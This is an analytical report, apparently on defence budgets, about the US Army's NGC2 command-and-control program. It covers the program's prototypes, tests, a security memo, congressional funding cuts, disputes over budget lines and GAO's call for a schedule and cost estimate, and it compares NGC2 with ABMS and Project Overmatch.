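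The Army plans to use AI in several layers of NGC2. GAO places AI and machine-learning services in the data layer, where they would help analyze and share tactical information. According to DefenseScoop's *Army plans to spend roughly $3B on next-gen command and control*, an Army spokesperson instead described AI as part of the infrastructure layer, where it would sort incoming data so that commanders have less to read. Some applications also use AI. The budget figures therefore don't show how much of NGC2 is AI spending, but the data and application layers together make up only 11 percent of the total.

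Anduril, a defense technology company, and Lockheed Martin lead the software prototypes. Anduril and a team that includes Palantir built one for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin built the other for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The Army used prototype agreements that fall outside the normal federal contracting rules, and it is keeping its call for commercial proposals open for two years so it can add or replace suppliers.

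Competition could recreate the old problem of systems that do not exchange data if two divisions use different software. Army officials told GAO that every unit should have the same data capabilities whichever software it uses. In June 2026 the Army assigned Anduril to link two divisions through NGC2 by the end of the year, according to Williams's *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (2026). In October it spread the application work among nine companies, with awards worth $93.6 million, as Ceder reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

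### Tests and a security warning

The Army first showed an NGC2 prototype at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2025 during Project Convergence Capstone 5, part of its series of joint warfare experiments. Officials called the demonstration a successful "proof of principle". General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, described the system as an "advanced, proven prototype" and expected to spread it across the Army very quickly.

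The 4th Infantry Division then tested the full set of layers about once a month from August 2025 to March 2026, in a series called Ivy Sting. The 25th tested Lockheed's software on equipment from C2 Fix, an earlier, quicker upgrade the Army had fielded to three divisions and part of a fourth. A larger exercise in Colorado in May 2026 prepared the 4th for Project Convergence Capstone 6 that summer, where the Army assessed the division's prototype under combat-like conditions.

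GAO found that the Army's own testers reported progress at an Ivy Sting event in early 2026, both in AI applications and in sharing data with other services and allies. The testers judged the radio and satellite links resilient, but noted that the event had not stressed them to full capacity. They left jamming, lost connections and a review of the system's vulnerabilities for later tests. The event is good evidence that the parts work together, but weak evidence that they would keep working while an enemy attacked the network.

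In an internal memo in September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, called the early version of the Anduril-led prototype "very high risk", Reuters reported the following month. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control which users saw which data, monitor what they did or verify that the software was secure. An intruder with one soldier's account might therefore have been able to read far more than that soldier needed without the Army noticing.

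The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a normal process for finding and fixing weaknesses. Anduril said the memo described an outdated version of the system, and Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. These answers are plausible for a prototype only a few months old, and the Army should be finding such problems early. But they don't show whether the current version is secure, and the testers still listed vulnerabilities as a subject for future work in 2026.

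By August 2026 the Army considered NGC2 ready to expand to more units, according to Terrill's *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026).

### What the Army requested and what Congress provided

The fiscal 2026 budget had no single line for NGC2. Army figures reported by DefenseScoop put the request at about $2.95 billion, although the parts an Army spokesperson listed add up to about $3.03 billion. GAO's later count was nearly $300 million higher. Almost all of that difference is in transport and infrastructure, where it is hardest to tell NGC2 purchases from radios the Army would have bought anyway.

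The Army called the request a "zero sum" realignment, meaning that it was moving money from existing programs rather than asking for more. This made NGC2's cost easier to defend, but it also meant Congress had to trace the money taken from many older programs to see what the Army was giving up.

In its report on the fiscal 2026 bill, the House Appropriations Committee complained of "the lack of a full budget proposal and detailed justification material". Senate appropriators were also unhappy, and told the Army's leaders to brief Congress every quarter on the Army Transformation Initiative, a wider reorganization that canceled programs and restructured commands, according to Schere and Minadeo (2025), in *Senate appropriators reprimand Army for being hush-hush on transformation initiative details*.

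The final amounts appear in the January 2026 joint explanatory statement from the House and Senate Appropriations Committees. The five budget lines below pay for the kinds of equipment and software that NGC2 covers, although the statement's tables don't label any line as NGC2. These lines probably make up a large part of the program's funding, though some of the money may be for other things.

| Army budget line, fiscal 2026, $ million | Request | Final |
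|---|---|---|
| Tactical Network Communication (procurement line 29) | 866.3 | 665.3 |
| Joint Battle Command-Platform (procurement line 106) | 165.4 | 60.4 |
| Army Command Post Integrated Infrastructure (procurement line 113) | 723.2 | 723.2 |
| Network Management Initialization and Service (procurement line 119) | 244.4 | 22.3 |
| Army Tactical Command and Control Hardware and Software (research line 124) | 430.9 | 436.9 |
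| Total | 2,430.2 | 1,908.1 |

The total fell by $522 million, including $205 million that the Army had asked Congress to move to its operating account, which pays for software licenses. The actual cut was about $317 million, or 13 percent.

Negotiators cut $201 million from the tactical network line because the money was "early to need", meaning that the Army had asked for it before it could use it. They cut $105 million from Joint Battle Command-Platform, an older system that shows vehicle crews where friendly forces are, mostly because the request exceeded the need or came too early. In their brief explanations, negotiators objected to timing and quantity. They did not say that NGC2's software had failed a test or that its requirements were wrong. The research line, which is the most likely to fund much of the software, gained $6 million for handheld computing.

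The Armed Services committees made the stronger demand. Their final fiscal 2026 authorization act withheld half of the Army's NGC2 money until the service explained how it planned to buy, test, integrate and field the system, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, had proposed a similar limit in the House. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* would have required detailed funding plans for the Army's current and new tactical network purchases.

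Withholding half gives the Army a strong reason to answer, but someone must first decide which spending counts as NGC2. Half would be about $1.65 billion by GAO's count and about $1.48 billion by the Army's lower total. The Army could therefore free up money by classifying a radio purchase as something other than NGC2.

The fiscal 2027 request was larger, and its exact amount is no easier to determine. The Washington Times (2026) reported $3.78 billion for NGC2 across multiple budget lines. Munoz, in *Pentagon budget 2027*, gave a combined $3.7 billion for NGC2 and C2NOW, a program that replaces an older battlefield network. If both figures describe the same total, the request for NGC2 alone was smaller than the newspaper reported.

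The House committee's fiscal 2027 bill proposed $3.2 billion less than the Pentagon had requested for selected weapon systems across the department, the Congressional Research Service found in August 2026. By then, Congress had passed neither the appropriations act nor the authorization act for the year.

### The dispute over flexible budget lines

The Army wants broader budget lines so that it can move money between products more easily. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, argued that they would let managers shift money "from stagnant or obsolete efforts to emerging needs", according to Breaking Defense's *Army C2 to see more budget line consolidation in FY27* (2026). This is a serious argument for a program like NGC2, because the Army writes its budget many months before it spends the money, and a radio that looked good then may do badly in a later field test.

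For fiscal 2026 the Army sought flexibility in two ways. It proposed 13 consolidations of budget lines, and the appropriators accepted all of them. These covered drones, defenses against drones and electronic warfare, but not NGC2. The Army also asked for a higher reprogramming limit under the name "Agile Funding", which would have let it move up to $50 million into or out of a procurement program, or up to $25 million for a research program, without the committees' approval. The existing limit was $15 million for both.

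The appropriators refused the higher limit and discouraged the services from asking again. In the joint explanatory statement, they wrote that the department already had enough authority to fix many of its problems, and that moving money during the year "without sufficient oversight" could delay programs and unsettle suppliers. They also blamed the Pentagon for some of the delay in approving transfers, because their own staff spent much of the time waiting for officials to explain the requests.

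The two answers differ less in practice than they seem to, because the limits don't cover most transfers within a line. If Congress merged a $300 million line for radios with a $300 million line for satellite terminals, the Army could usually move $100 million from one to the other without asking Congress, twice what the higher limit would have allowed between separate lines.

The Army next turned to merging NGC2-related budget lines. Obadal expected the fiscal 2027 budget to cut their number by 35 percent. The Army ended up consolidating about half of the lines in its command-and-control portfolio, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY '27*. The Army said that this flexibility and the requested funding would let it equip two divisions with the full system and buy equipment toward three more. Obadal also planned to push for more flexible funding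 in fiscal 2028, Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing Budget Line Consolidation For C2 In FY '27* reported about two months after the appropriators had discouraged such requests.

The committees said they would support mergers when the department gave a good justification early enough, and they asked for briefings before each new proposal. They had also moved the $205 million for software licenses when the Army asked, which showed that the ordinary process could accommodate the service.

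Broader budget lines would be easier to accept if Congress had another way to follow the spending. The Pentagon sends the committees quarterly reports on procurement and research spending, but those reports are organized by budget line, so they become less informative when lines merge. The Army could also report its spending on each product and each division. Managers could then replace a bad radio quickly, and appropriators could still see what they had bought instead.

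### The missing schedule and cost estimate

GAO largely approved of the Army's flexible approach to development. It found that the Army collected soldiers' comments, changed equipment after tests and avoided locking itself into particular suppliers, much as successful companies do. But it objected that nobody could say what the whole program would cost or which units would receive it each year.

The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps, the larger headquarters that command several divisions, by the end of fiscal 2032. Officials had detailed plans only through fiscal 2027. They put the cost of the full system for the 4th Infantry Division at more than $1 billion and said an armored division would probably cost more to equip than an airborne one.

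Officials based their estimate of several billion dollars a year on equipping two units annually. By a rough calculation, the Army would then equip 12 units from fiscal 2027 through 2032, for a total of 13 with the 4th Infantry Division, two short of its goal of 15. The Army could still reach 15 by speeding up, and its plan to buy equipment toward three more divisions suggests that it intends to. But a faster pace would need more money in some years, and without a schedule, Congress has no estimate of how much.

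Army officials said they would produce better long-term estimates after the planning phase, once the two divisions had finished experimenting. That justifies giving a wide range instead of a precise figure, but not withholding any figure while requesting more than $3 billion a year. The Army planned separate estimates for NGC2's software programs, but the transport layer, which accounts for more than half of the fiscal 2026 request, uses other procedures.

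The requirements were also unfinished. The Army set out NGC2's general characteristics in 2024 and later updated them twice, partly in response to tests. In 2026 it was still writing the more detailed documents for each layer and type of unit, and it did not expect baseline equipment lists for transport and infrastructure until the start of fiscal 2028. Loose requirements make sense for software that the Army can change every few weeks, but they are riskier for radios because the Army may buy thousands before it knows how many each kind of division needs.

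The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations: a schedule that names units by year and a preliminary life-cycle estimate, which GAO wanted with the fiscal 2028 budget request. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, whose I Corps is responsible for fielding NGC2, said the timeline depended on the resources available, according to Ceder's *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (2026).

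### ABMS and the cost of starting early

The Air Force had faced the same criticism six years earlier. It began ABMS as a replacement for aging radar and command aircraft, then expanded it into a network linking many aircraft, satellites and ground stations. In April 2020 GAO found that the Air Force had started development without key elements of a business case, including firm requirements and a cost estimate. GAO recommended that the service prepare the estimate, show that it could afford the program, plan how to mature the technology and write down who had the authority to make decisions.

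Congress responded by providing about $159 million for ABMS in fiscal 2021, just over half of the roughly $302 million the Air Force had requested. The Air Force asked for about $204 million the following year, and by fiscal 2024 its request had reached $500 million.

NGC2 was further along when GAO examined it than ABMS was in 2020. Soldiers had used two NGC2 prototypes in repeated exercises, while the Air Force had still been working out which technologies ABMS would need. NGC2 therefore carries less technical risk but more financial risk, because the Army was asking for about ten times as much in a single year and still had no cost estimate for the whole program.

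### Project Overmatch and what the public can see

The Navy's Project Overmatch connects ships, aircraft and unmanned vehicles, but the Navy has said little about how it does so. Its funding was about $73 million in fiscal 2022. The Navy requested about $195 million for fiscal 2023, and the amount leveled off the next year.

Overmatch is hard to find in the fiscal 2026 tables. Most of its money is probably in Navy research line 77, Digital Warfare Office, for which Congress provided the full $151.3 million requested. The name Overmatch appears instead beside line 54, for automated software testing. Congress raised that line from $9.9 million to $29.9 million and assigned the extra $20 million to testing for Overmatch.

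The secrecy is reasonable because a public description of how the fleet communicates could help an enemy jam those communications. Appropriators can also review classified material. But the public cannot tell from the funding amounts whether the Navy has met its goals or changed them.

| Program | Requirements when the service sought money | Public view of the funding | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
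| NGC2 | General characteristics set, unit equipment lists unfinished | Many lines, with totals that differ by source | Cuts to related lines, and half the money withheld pending a report |
| ABMS | Not firm in 2020 | A line under its own name | Fiscal 2021 request cut by nearly half |
| Project Overmatch | Few public details | Mostly under another name | Likely main line fully funded in fiscal 2026, with $20 million added for testing |

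ABMS was the easiest of the three programs to identify in the budget and took the deepest cut. Three programs are too few to show that its visibility caused the deeper cut, especially since ABMS also had the weakest plan. Still, a service that expects skeptical questions has little incentive to put all of a program's money under one clear name. Appropriators could strengthen that incentive by treating well-documented programs more generously.

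The timing of GAO's reviews also affected what Congress could do. The ABMS review came out about eight months before Congress settled the fiscal 2021 budget. The NGC2 review came out in August 2026, two months after the House committee had approved its fiscal 2027 bill. The fiscal 2028 bill will be the first that the House subcommittee can write using GAO's NGC2 findings and perhaps the Army's own cost estimate.
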